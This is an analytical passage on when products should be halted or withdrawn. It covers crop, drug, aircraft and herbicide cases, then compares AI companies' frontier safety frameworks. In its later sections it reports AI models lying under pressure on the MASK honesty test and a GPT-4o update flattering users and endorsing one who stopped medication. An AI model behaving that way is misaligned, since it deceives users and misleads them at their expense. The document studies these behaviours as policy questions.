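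The panel agreed with EPA that tests might not show that a threshold had been crossed until resistance was too widespread to reverse. It recommended acting on visible root damage and starting preventive measures before anyone suspected resistance. It also asked EPA to distinguish a local outbreak from resistance across an area. The available evidence suggested responding within 20 to 50 kilometres of an outbreak, but the panel thought a response on that scale might not be feasible. A halt limited to an "affected area" is hard to enforce if nobody has defined the area's size.

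When EPA proposed new rules in January 2015, there were already reports of rootworm resistance to two Bt proteins in parts of Iowa and Illinois. It finalized a softer version in February 2016. The triggers for review were now much clearer. Unglesbee's *Rootworm Rules Update* reported that companies had to investigate when larvae destroyed one ring of roots on corn with a single rootworm protein, or half a ring on corn with more than one.

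The response later became weaker. EPA's *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance* limits action to within half a mile of a resistant site. That area is about 2 square kilometres, compared with more than 1,200 for a circle with a 20-kilometre radius. Companies must work with farmers there on measures such as planting soybeans or a different type of Bt corn, but the framework does not list a halt in sales among the measures. Farmers did not have to follow the companies' recommendations. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik told Unglesbee that nobody faced consequences for ignoring the advice, and that companies had been put in charge of encouraging practices that would reduce their own sales.

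Four months later, EPA's Office of Inspector General called a regional sales stop a "critical component" of any remedial plan. It recommended that companies write their plans before resistance appears, that EPA require a single test for rootworm resistance, and that farmers and researchers be able to report problems directly to the agency. EPA agreed. EPA's *Non-PRIA (Pesticide Registration Improvement Act) Labeling Amendment* (2022), which covers a newer Pioneer corn, still requires a "remedial action plan" for caterpillars but "mitigation and notification actions" for rootworm.

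### A halt in Puerto Rico

Companies stopped commercial sales of one type of Bt corn in Puerto Rico until the fall armyworm, a caterpillar, might become vulnerable again to Cry1F, a protein the corn made. Farmers there had reported that armyworms were damaging the corn. In *Discovery and Characterization of Field Resistance to Bt Maize*, Storer, Babcock and colleagues (2010) showed in laboratory tests that the insects had inherited resistance. The researchers suggested that the island's geography, an unusually large armyworm population in 2006 and a drought that killed off other food plants had all contributed.

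The halt came before the September 2010 terms, so it is not evidence that those terms worked. It was also easier than halting sales in Iowa. Laboratory tests gave a clear result, the sea marked the boundary of the affected area, and the Puerto Rican market was small, so the companies probably gave up little revenue.

This halt did not contain the resistance. Huang, Qureshi and colleagues (2014), in *Cry1F Resistance in Fall Armyworm Spodoptera frugiperda*, found resistant armyworms in south Florida and concluded that they had probably migrated from Puerto Rico. Armyworms can fly long distances, so a halt that covers only the place where resistance first appears may be too narrow or too late.

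### Natalizumab's return

The FDA approved natalizumab (Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales and stopped giving it to patients in trials after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. One of the two had died. Researchers soon found a third case, in a patient who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease and whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour.

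The suspension gave researchers time to look for more cases. They examined 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials and found none beyond the three already known. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months of treatment, but with only three cases the true figure could have been from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

The drug's benefits were also clearer by then. In a two-year trial, disability worsened in 17 percent of patients on natalizumab and 29 percent of those on a placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated, about 120 fewer had worsening disability, while roughly one developed PML. Because the trial compared natalizumab with a placebo, its advantage over other multiple sclerosis drugs was less certain.

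The FDA's advisers voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back, and the agency allowed sales to resume in June 2006 under several conditions. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could supply it, and every patient had to enrol in a monitoring programme. Patients generally had to take it without other drugs that affect the immune system, because all three people with PML had also taken such drugs. Staff went through a checklist of symptoms before each infusion, and doctors assessed patients after three months, six months and every six months from then on.

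By February 2012 there had been 212 cases of PML among about 99,600 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. This was twice the original estimate but within its range of uncertainty, and many patients had by then taken the drug for longer. The monitoring also helped doctors work out who was most at risk. They could not have learned this if the drug had stayed off the market, but some patients died in the meantime. Among patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML, the risk was about 11 per 1,000 for those who had previously taken immunosuppressants and had used natalizumab for more than two years. For patients without the antibodies, it was below 0.1 per 1,000.

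### Alosetron's return

Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, treats irritable bowel syndrome in women whose main symptom is diarrhoea. The FDA approved it in February 2000. By November the agency had reviewed 70 serious cases among users: 49 of ischaemic colitis, in which poor blood flow damages the bowel, and 21 of severe constipation. Ten patients had needed surgery and three had died. Glaxo Wellcome withdrew the drug that month, after discussing possible restrictions with the FDA.

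Many patients asked for the drug back because some had found nothing else that let them leave home or hold a job. Public Citizen had petitioned for its removal, and critics thought no risk of death was acceptable for a nonfatal condition. In June 2002 the FDA allowed the drug to return, but only for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had not helped. The agency estimated that fewer than 5 percent of people with the syndrome had a severe form.

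The starting dose was half the original, and women had to stop taking the drug if the full dose had not helped after four weeks. Doctors had to declare that they were qualified to prescribe it, and each patient signed an agreement acknowledging the risks. The FDA accepted a risk of ischaemic colitis estimated from trials at about 3 per 1,000 women over six months.

Later reviews of patients in the restricted programme found about one case of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patient-years, well below the trial rate. The lower dose and better selection of patients may explain some of the difference, but the reviews relied on reported cases and probably missed others.

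The natalizumab suspension had produced a much better estimate of the risk. Alosetron came back mainly because the FDA limited it to people with more to gain. Neither company changed its drug. Both drugs would have stayed off the market permanently if resuming sales had required a safer drug. If it had required only a plan, as with caterpillar-resistant corn, they could have returned without anyone judging whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

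### Testing a redesigned blanket

The blanket company can redesign its product and resume sales once 500 blankets of the new design pass an overheating test. If the test imitated a year of normal use and no blanket burned anyone, the company could be 95 percent confident that the yearly burn rate was below about 600 per 100,000 blankets, but the threshold for halting sales is four per 100,000. To show with the same confidence, by counting burns alone, that the new design was below that threshold, the company would need about 75,000 blankets in use for a year without a burn.

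A test on 500 blankets is much more useful if the laboratory already knows the cause. Suppose the old charger overheated almost every time someone folded the blanket in half. If the new one stays cool in 500 folded blankets, the company has good evidence that it fixed that fault. Passing the test shows little about safety if nobody knows why the old blankets burned people. In that case, the company could sell a limited number to customers who agree to report every problem, an approach like the one the FDA used for natalizumab, and set a stricter threshold for halting sales again.

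## Deciding who acts and what happens if nobody does

The blanket company lets its head of product safety decide when to halt sales, but the company pays her salary and the chief executive could replace her. The decision can instead go to an outside committee or a regulator, or permission to sell can expire unless someone renews it. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear and everyone would rather wait.

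| Arrangement | In its favour | How it fails | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller decides | It often sees the evidence first and can stop shipments the same day | It loses money by stopping | Sales continue |
| An independent committee advises | Its members have no sales to protect | Others can ignore its advice, and may control its data and budget | Sales continue |
| A regulator orders | It can overrule the seller | It may need years of legal procedure, and industry and customers put pressure on it | Sales continue |
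| Permission expires by default | Delay no longer helps the seller | A useful product can lapse by oversight, or renewal can become a formality | Sales stop |

Sellers sometimes act quickly. Biogen Idec and Elan suspended sales of natalizumab after only three months on the market. They had to consider lawsuits and their reputations, as well as their patients. A seller has less reason to stop when the harm is slow or falls on outsiders. AI companies mostly leave the final decision to their own executives.

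The boards that apply statistical stopping rules in medical trials only advise, but a company that ignored a board's advice would have to explain why it kept treating patients. The tramadol committee, which the drug's seller funded, had less influence.

The C/L rule can help choose what happens when the people responsible cannot agree. Given the blanket's costs, stopping sales is the better default if the chance of danger is above one in ten, and continuing is better below that. Expiry therefore suits new products better than products with long safety records.

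### A request to stop shipping Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients receive a single, irreversible dose. Halting sales therefore protects only untreated patients, some of whom may lose the ability to walk while they wait.

In March 2025 its maker, Sarepta, reported that a teenage boy had died of acute liver failure after treatment, and in June it reported a second such death. Both boys had already lost the ability to walk. Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could not walk but kept supplying those who could. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had died of liver failure in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene.

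On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that it had seen no new danger in patients who could walk. Three days later it agreed to pause shipments from 22 July. The FDA then said it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. On 28 July it said that Elevidys had not caused his death and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, which Sarepta did. In November the FDA limited the approval to those patients and added a prominent warning about liver failure.

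| Step | Specified beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Doctors monitor patients' livers after treatment | Yes, on the label |
| Sarepta reports deaths to the FDA | Yes, by law |
| A certain number of deaths stops shipments | No |
| The FDA asks for a voluntary pause | No |
| Shipments resume once the evidence meets a standard | No |

The FDA could have tried to suspend Sarepta's licence, but it would have had to defend that order. Asking the company to stop shipments was faster, though the company could refuse. Because no restart condition had been set, outsiders could not tell what evidence had made shipments acceptable again. The FDA had cited the three liver-failure deaths in its original request, and the finding about the Brazilian boy did not change what anyone knew about those deaths.

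### Four years to withdraw Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In its first large trial, 37 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on a placebo. The FDA approved it in 2011 under accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early evidence if it then runs a trial to confirm the benefit.

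The confirming trial enrolled about 1,700 women and found almost no difference. Eleven percent of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent on the placebo, and their babies were no healthier. It still took the FDA four years to end sales:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The company announces that the trial has failed |
| October 2019 | The FDA's advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal |
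| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company asks for a hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place, and advisers vote 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market |
| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist order withdrawal |

Most women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of early birth than the American women in the first, so the company could argue that Makena might still help the women at highest risk, who had no other approved drug. That was a reason to run another trial, but it did not show that Makena worked. Meanwhile, women kept taking a drug with known side effects and no confirmed benefit, and the company kept earning money from it. Shortly before the final order, the company offered to withdraw Makena but wanted a winding-down period so that women could finish their treatment.

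Delays like this led Congress to change the law in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirming trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and companies must report on their progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with a faster procedure. The company gets written notice, a chance to meet the commissioner and a written appeal. It can also ask for a meeting of advisers if they have not already considered the matter. The public can comment.

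Approval still does not lapse when a trial fails, so the FDA has to start the procedure to withdraw it. If Makena's approval had been set to expire a year after the failed trial, sales would have ended in March 2020 unless the FDA renewed it, and the company would have had a strong reason to settle quickly whether the drug should stay on the market.

### The 737 MAX estimate

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, and in December the agency estimated how many more fatal crashes to expect if nobody fixed the fault.

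The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes the method, which multiplies three quantities:

expected fatal accidents = number of malfunctions over the fleet's remaining life × chance that a malfunction leads to an accident × chance that people exposed to the accident die

The FAA predicted 15.4 fatal Boeing 737 Max accidents. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifetime of about 45 years. The FAA also assumed that 99 of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

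The result depends heavily on that last assumption. If every crew that failed to react had a fatal crash, 15.4 accidents would correspond to about 1,540 malfunctions. If only 90 of 100 crews reacted, the same malfunctions would cause 154 accidents. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer who has used the method, said in The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

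There was already reason to doubt the assumed rate of one in 100, because one of the two known malfunctions had ended in a crash. The other had occurred on the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew recover.

The FAA's handbook calls for corrective action when the expected number of fatal accidents is above 0.02. The estimate for the 737 MAX was 770 times that. But a directive to pilots counts as corrective action, and the FAA had already issued one. The handbook sets no threshold of expected accidents for grounding an aircraft, and only the head of the FAA can order a grounding. The National Academies thought the handbook should not set one, so that the head of the agency can use judgement.

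The closest thing to a grounding threshold is a separate limit on individual risk, under which aircraft should not carry passengers if a fault gives each person more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying per flight-hour. If each MAX flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, 15.4 fatal accidents would mean a risk of roughly 1 in 28 million per flight-hour.

Most of the predicted crashes were also far in the future, when thousands of MAX aircraft would be flying. Only about 300 were in service that winter. On the same rough assumptions, the expected number of fatal crashes among them in six months was 0.016, or between two and three deaths with 150 people on each aircraft. The handbook allows up to three while a fix is under way. By the FAA's figures, grounding the fleet until Boeing changed the software would have prevented very little. If half of all crews had failed to react, the expected number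 of crashes in those six months would have been 0.8, and the case for grounding would have been overwhelming.

Boeing said the FAA had agreed that the interim measures were enough to keep the aircraft flying, according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later told Congress that the crash estimate showed an "unacceptable level of risk", but said the agency had started to act on it. Passengers could not judge for themselves, because the estimate became public only when a House committee released it in December 2019.

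The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns* quotes the FAA as saying that it completed a new estimate two days later, while investigators worked overnight on satellite data that might link the two accidents. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and others had done so. A rule could have made the December estimate trigger a review, for example by requiring the head of the FAA to publish reasons for letting an aircraft fly when the agency expects more than one fatal accident. That would have exposed the assumption about crews to outside criticism three months before the second crash.

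### Dicamba's expiry dates

Dicamba is an old weedkiller that damages most broad-leaved plants, including ordinary soybeans. It drifts on the wind and can evaporate days after spraying, so farmers used it mainly before their crops came up. Monsanto then engineered soybeans and cotton to survive it, so farmers could spray over the growing plants in summer. Much of the risk fell on neighbours who had not bought the product.

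EPA approved this use in November 2016. It expected no damage outside the sprayed fields, but it set an expiry date so that it could easily change the approval or let it lapse. The approval, reprinted in Center for Food Safety and Earthjustice's *Petitioners' Excerpts of Record Volume I* (2018), would end automatically on 9 November 2018 unless EPA first determined that "off-site incidents are not occurring at unacceptable frequencies or levels". EPA did not say how many incidents would be unacceptable. Any extension would end by November 2021 unless EPA made the same finding again, along with a similar one about weeds becoming resistant.

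By the end of the 2017 season, state agencies were investigating 2,708 dicamba complaints, and scientists estimated that the herbicide had damaged 3.6 million acres of soybeans, about 4 percent of the national crop (Fletcher, 2020, appeals court opinion in *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*). EPA tightened the rules for spraying, and the head of its pesticide office said that "2018 cannot look like 2017". Complaints fell to about 1,400 in 2018. They fell from 250 to 29 in Minnesota, which had banned spraying on hot days and after 20 June, but rose from 245 to 330 in Illinois, which added no restrictions of its own.

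EPA renewed the approval on 31 October 2018, nine days before it would have lapsed. Its decision did not include the finding that the 2016 approval had required. EPA treated the renewal as a "new use" and concluded that, with further restrictions, dicamba would not significantly increase the risk of unreasonable harm. The new approval would lapse in December 2020 "unless the EPA takes further action", wording that set no test for an extension up to the 2021 limit. In its announcement, EPA (2018) said it was providing certainty for the coming season.

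The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Deviated from Typical Procedures in Its 2018 Dicamba Pesticide Registration Decision* (2021) found that the agency had skipped required peer reviews. Senior managers had changed scientific documents or left out some of the staff's conclusions, and scientists felt unable to speak freely. EPA did not dispute the findings. It replied that past leaders "consciously chose to advance a policy outcome" in a way inconsistent with its scientific integrity policy, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA dodged science policy for weedkiller*.

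The expiry date also delayed a court ruling. Farm and environmental groups had challenged the 2016 approval, and judges heard the case in August 2018. EPA's renewal replaced that approval before they ruled, so they dismissed the challenge as moot and the groups had to file a new one. In June 2020 the court struck down the renewal. Judge Fletcher wrote that EPA had understated the damage and ignored evidence that farmers could hardly follow its rules. At one location in Indiana, wind and other weather left only 47 hours in June 2018 when spraying was legal. EPA still let farmers use existing stocks until the end of July.

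Less than five months after the ruling, EPA (2020) announced new approvals lasting until 2025, with a cut-off date for spraying each summer and wider buffers. These restrictions did not prevent the damage. EPA (2021) received about 3,500 incident reports from the next season, with more than a million acres of soybeans allegedly damaged, and found little change from earlier years. It had previously estimated that only one in 25 incidents was reported to it.

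In February 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona struck down the new approvals in *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) because EPA had skipped the legally required public comment period. The judge also called EPA's reasoning "circular" because EPA had been so confident that its restrictions would stop the drift that it had not counted what drift would cost the neighbours. EPA again let farmers use up existing stocks that year, but summer spraying was illegal in 2025. In February 2026, EPA approved dicamba for two more growing seasons, with new limits on spraying in hot weather.

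### Whether expiry shifted the burden of proof

The expiry date gave EPA more power over the sellers. In 2018 it could have ended summer spraying by doing nothing, and the companies accepted new restrictions to get their renewal. In 2021 the approvals in force were for five years, so doing nothing would have left them in place. EPA was reviewing whether farmers could use dicamba over growing crops without unreasonable risk, but said the legal process for restricting or cancelling the approvals was unlikely to finish before the 2022 season.

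The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. The 2016 test required EPA to find that the damage was not at an unacceptable level, so doubt should have counted against the sellers, but in practice it helped them. EPA described the damage as "potential" or "alleged" and declined to estimate it. It also said that complaints might overstate the problem, though its only source for this was Monsanto. The court found overwhelming evidence that complaints understated the problem.

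The timing favoured renewal too. The approval was due to lapse in November, when farmers were planning their seed purchases for the next year. They had planted 56 million acres with dicamba-tolerant seed in 2018, up from 27 million the year before. Some bought the seed only to protect their crops from their neighbours' spraying, so the damage increased sales. These purchases also left fewer vulnerable fields, so complaints could have fallen even if just as much dicamba was drifting.

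A numerical threshold would have made the 2016 test much harder to avoid. If EPA had promised to let the approval lapse after any season with more than 1,000 official complaints, the 2017 and 2018 seasons would both have exceeded that threshold. EPA could still have granted a new approval under another part of the law, but doing so would have openly contradicted its promise.

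## What AI companies have committed to

Like EPA's test for dicamba, most frontier safety frameworks set no numerical limit and let whoever wrote them judge the result. AI companies write the frameworks, and they stand to lose revenue from a halt.

### How many companies promise to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve AI developers. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, which means releasing a model to users, and eight had conditions for halting development:

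| Conditions for halting | Companies |
|---|---|
| Deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Five of the six companies in the top row published new frameworks in 2026, and so did xAI. Two of the changes affect the count. xAI now makes both development and release conditional on acceptable risk, which moves it to the top row. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, so it belongs in the table only if a promise that depends on other companies still counts. If the other companies have kept their terms, the totals are now nine and nine with Anthropic, or eight and eight without it.

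METR counted generously. NVIDIA qualified by referring to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves open when a pause would be necessary.

### Launch gates

Almost all of these promises set conditions that must be met before a model is released. Amazon "will not deploy" a model without adequate safeguards if it could, for example, guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, rules out releasing a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. Under its older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses, OpenAI would halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs.

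Microsoft makes the broadest promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). If it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it will pause both development and deployment until it can. It rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, and releases a model only when every rating is low or medium. Microsoft defines the ratings with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (real help to an attacker) rather than numbers because it considers descriptions more flexible.

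Google DeepMind tightened one rule and loosened another in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The previous version gave conditions for accepting a risk as examples. The new version omits the words "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements. It also specifies that the company needs safeguards against misuse only for external releases. The company can keep developing a model without them if it has protected the model well enough against theft.

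Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one but the company judges that the danger is still distant, the company may move the threshold. This is sensible after a false alarm, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the alarm was false or the company was reluctant to act.

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 and called the new one "more rigorous" (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The old framework labeled its two highest risk levels "Do not release" and "Stop development". The new one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, labels them "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". The rules changed less than the labels, because both versions let Meta proceed once it has reduced the risk to a moderate level. The new version is stricter in one way, in that a model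 can now reach the highest level because of what might happen during its development. Muse Spark was the first model released under the new rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels".

As with tramadol, whether a product meets the condition for halting sales depends heavily on what it is compared with. OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon relative to the tools available in 2021. Amazon asks how much it adds to publicly available research and tools. Microsoft also takes account of models that anyone can download. Google DeepMind considers whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If the comparison moves with the market, unlike OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline, a model that would have failed the test one year can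 pass the next because competitors have released similar ones. The extra risk from one more such model may still be small.

### Models already on sale

Companies are much less specific about withdrawing a model that people already use. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's comparison was the clearest. Under that version, if the company could not quickly make a model safe enough, it would replace it with a less capable one until the required safeguards were ready. xAI's current framework (2026) allows but does not require a shutdown. If running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" that system while it develops a narrower response.

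| Company | Before launch | Once the model is on sale | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No release if the remaining risk is too high | Staff investigate and contain incidents | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Google DeepMind | No release until an internal review accepts the remaining risk | The company may update its risk assessment and safeguards | An "appropriate governance function" |
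| Meta | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | A major incident leads to an updated safety report | The Chief AI Officer |
| Microsoft | No release above medium risk | A pause in deployment if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | No release without adequate safeguards | New tests before major updates | Senior leadership |
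| xAI | No release unless xAI judges the risks acceptable | A temporary shutdown is possible | xAI, which assigns "risk owners" to identified risks |

Microsoft's promise to pause deployment could cover models already on sale, but it does not specify whether existing customers would lose access.

When OpenAI accepts the risk of releasing a model, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which those reasons might no longer hold. To turn this record into halt conditions, OpenAI would have to publish it and state what it would do if each condition occurred.

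Meta's framework allows the release of models that people can download to their own computers. No company can withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. A company loses control of these models when it releases them, so its conditions for release should be correspondingly strict.

All six companies keep the final decision inside the firm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive can accept the remaining risk and release the model anyway. Google DeepMind's governance section is one paragraph and names no office or person. A critic called that section "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, but otherwise thought the update was an improvement.

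Most of the frameworks also exclude slow harms to society. Meta's framework, for instance, covers only catastrophic outcomes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and leaves gradual harms to other processes.

### An outside evaluation of the frameworks

These promises depend mostly on what "acceptable" and "adequate" mean. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They say a company should set one threshold for how dangerous a model is and another for how well its safeguards work. If the model crosses the first threshold and its safeguards don't meet the second, the company should pause until the safeguards improve.

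Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The category that covers thresholds and promises to pause had a median of 17 percent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 39 percent in that category, the lowest such figure of the four categories.

Stelling and colleagues wrote that companies had not defined what would trigger action. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing serious steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who could veto a release.

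These scores rate only companies' written policies. A company might act cautiously despite a vague policy or ignore a precise one, as xAI soon did.

### xAI's numerical criteria

The framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August 2025 contained two numbers, which it called its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment":

- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. xAI had written the set of queries with SecureBio, an organization that works on preventing pandemics.
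- The model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie. The score is the share of questions on which the model contradicts its own belief.

Both thresholds were lenient. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted queries and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 phrasings of a question has a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95^14) of getting at least one answer. On MASK, a model could lie on 49 questions out of 100 and still pass.

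Even so, these were real thresholds, and outsiders could check at least the second one. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, soon gave them reason to. It reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK for a new coding model, which xAI released despite the result.

The company said the MASK result did not raise serious concerns because it had built the model for coding and did "not expect it to be widely used as general-purpose assistant". It suggested that the result might be partly due to the model's safety training, which taught it to answer any question that showed no clear intent to do harm. It also noted that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in the areas most useful for building weapons or hacking.

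This argument has some merit, since a test of lying under pressure may be a poor guide to the risks of a coding tool. But programmers also need honest answers about whether their code works. xAI explained on the same card that it had run its general tests because people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. xAI had published the criterion only six days before the date on the card, yet it had no exception for coding models. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

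The card also gave no result for the restricted biology and chemistry queries. It reported that, in a different test, the model had answered none of a broader set of criminal requests.

xAI's next release, described in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), can reason before it answers or skip the reasoning to save time. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, its dishonesty rate was 47 percent with reasoning and 63 percent without. The model therefore met the criterion with reasoning and failed it without, and the criterion did not specify which setting to test.

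In December, xAI (2025) issued a revised framework that kept both numbers, but the version of 30 June 2026 removed them. xAI now compares each risk with a set of tiers, adds a safety margin and makes "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". No score on MASK now rules out a release, though xAI still runs the test, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists a correction to the results.

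The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on much more than their frameworks, moved xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade.

### What the law can force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. It therefore does little to address harms such as addiction or unemployment.

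Legislators did not set the thresholds or require a company to stop when a model crosses one. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size might not change a company's decision, since halting sales in the blanket example left the maker $6 million worse off than continuing.

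SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague. If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 in early 2026, California could have pointed to a limit of 50 percent and a score of 71.9 percent, both published. Under the June framework, which relies on xAI's overall judgement, the state would have to show that xAI did not actually hold the judgement it stated. xAI has not said that it dropped the numbers for this reason.

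The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Two of its measures come close to requiring a halt condition:

| Measure | What a company must do |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | Define measurable tiers for each serious risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached |
| 4.2 | Proceed with development, sale or use only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise take steps to make them acceptable first |

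Requiring a tier that the model has not reached is useful, because a threshold it has already crossed can no longer serve as a warning. Measure 4.2 also covers risks that a company can foresee becoming unacceptable soon, and the steps it lists include withdrawing or recalling a model. xAI's June framework repeats much of the measure's wording, but the options it lists are limiting access, adding controls and doing another risk assessment.

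Companies are still far from meeting Measure 4.1 for harms that spread through society. The Code covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort people's beliefs on a large scale. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Microsoft is still researching what level of manipulation would be acceptable.

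Under both measures, the company itself judges whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Act, however, lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The Act also applies to companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined when the Code came out in 2025.

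The EU can therefore force a halt to sales, while California cannot under SB 53. But the Commission has to decide to use that power, just as the FDA had to with Makena. A model that crosses one of its developer's tiers stays on sale until the developer or the Commission acts.

### The withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update had reached all users by 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the new version flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. In one, it praised someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

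OpenAI acted because of users' reports and its own observations, not because of a halt condition. Its Preparedness Framework, which it had revised on 15 April, tracked the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves, but not flattery.

OpenAI later explained that it had not tested the update for flattery before launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It could have tested for flattery, since researchers at Anthropic had published ways of measuring it, under the name sycophancy, in 2023. xAI uses an adapted version of these measures.

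Users approved of the update, and people often enjoy flattery. A halt condition that relied on asking users whether they liked the product, much as the Sora promise did, might well have let the update through.

OpenAI also gave up little by withdrawing the update, because the previous version was ready to use and nobody lost access to ChatGPT. Under the C/L rule, C was close to zero, so a few days of complaints were enough to justify the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would act as quickly if it had to close a profitable product with no replacement.

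Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking its launch, even if the model did well on other measures. This would have given the uneasy testers more influence. But it is another launch condition without a set threshold, and it does not commit OpenAI to withdrawing a model that starts to flatter people after release.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

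In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking into software than earlier ones. The company gave selected organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It did not put the model on general sale.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

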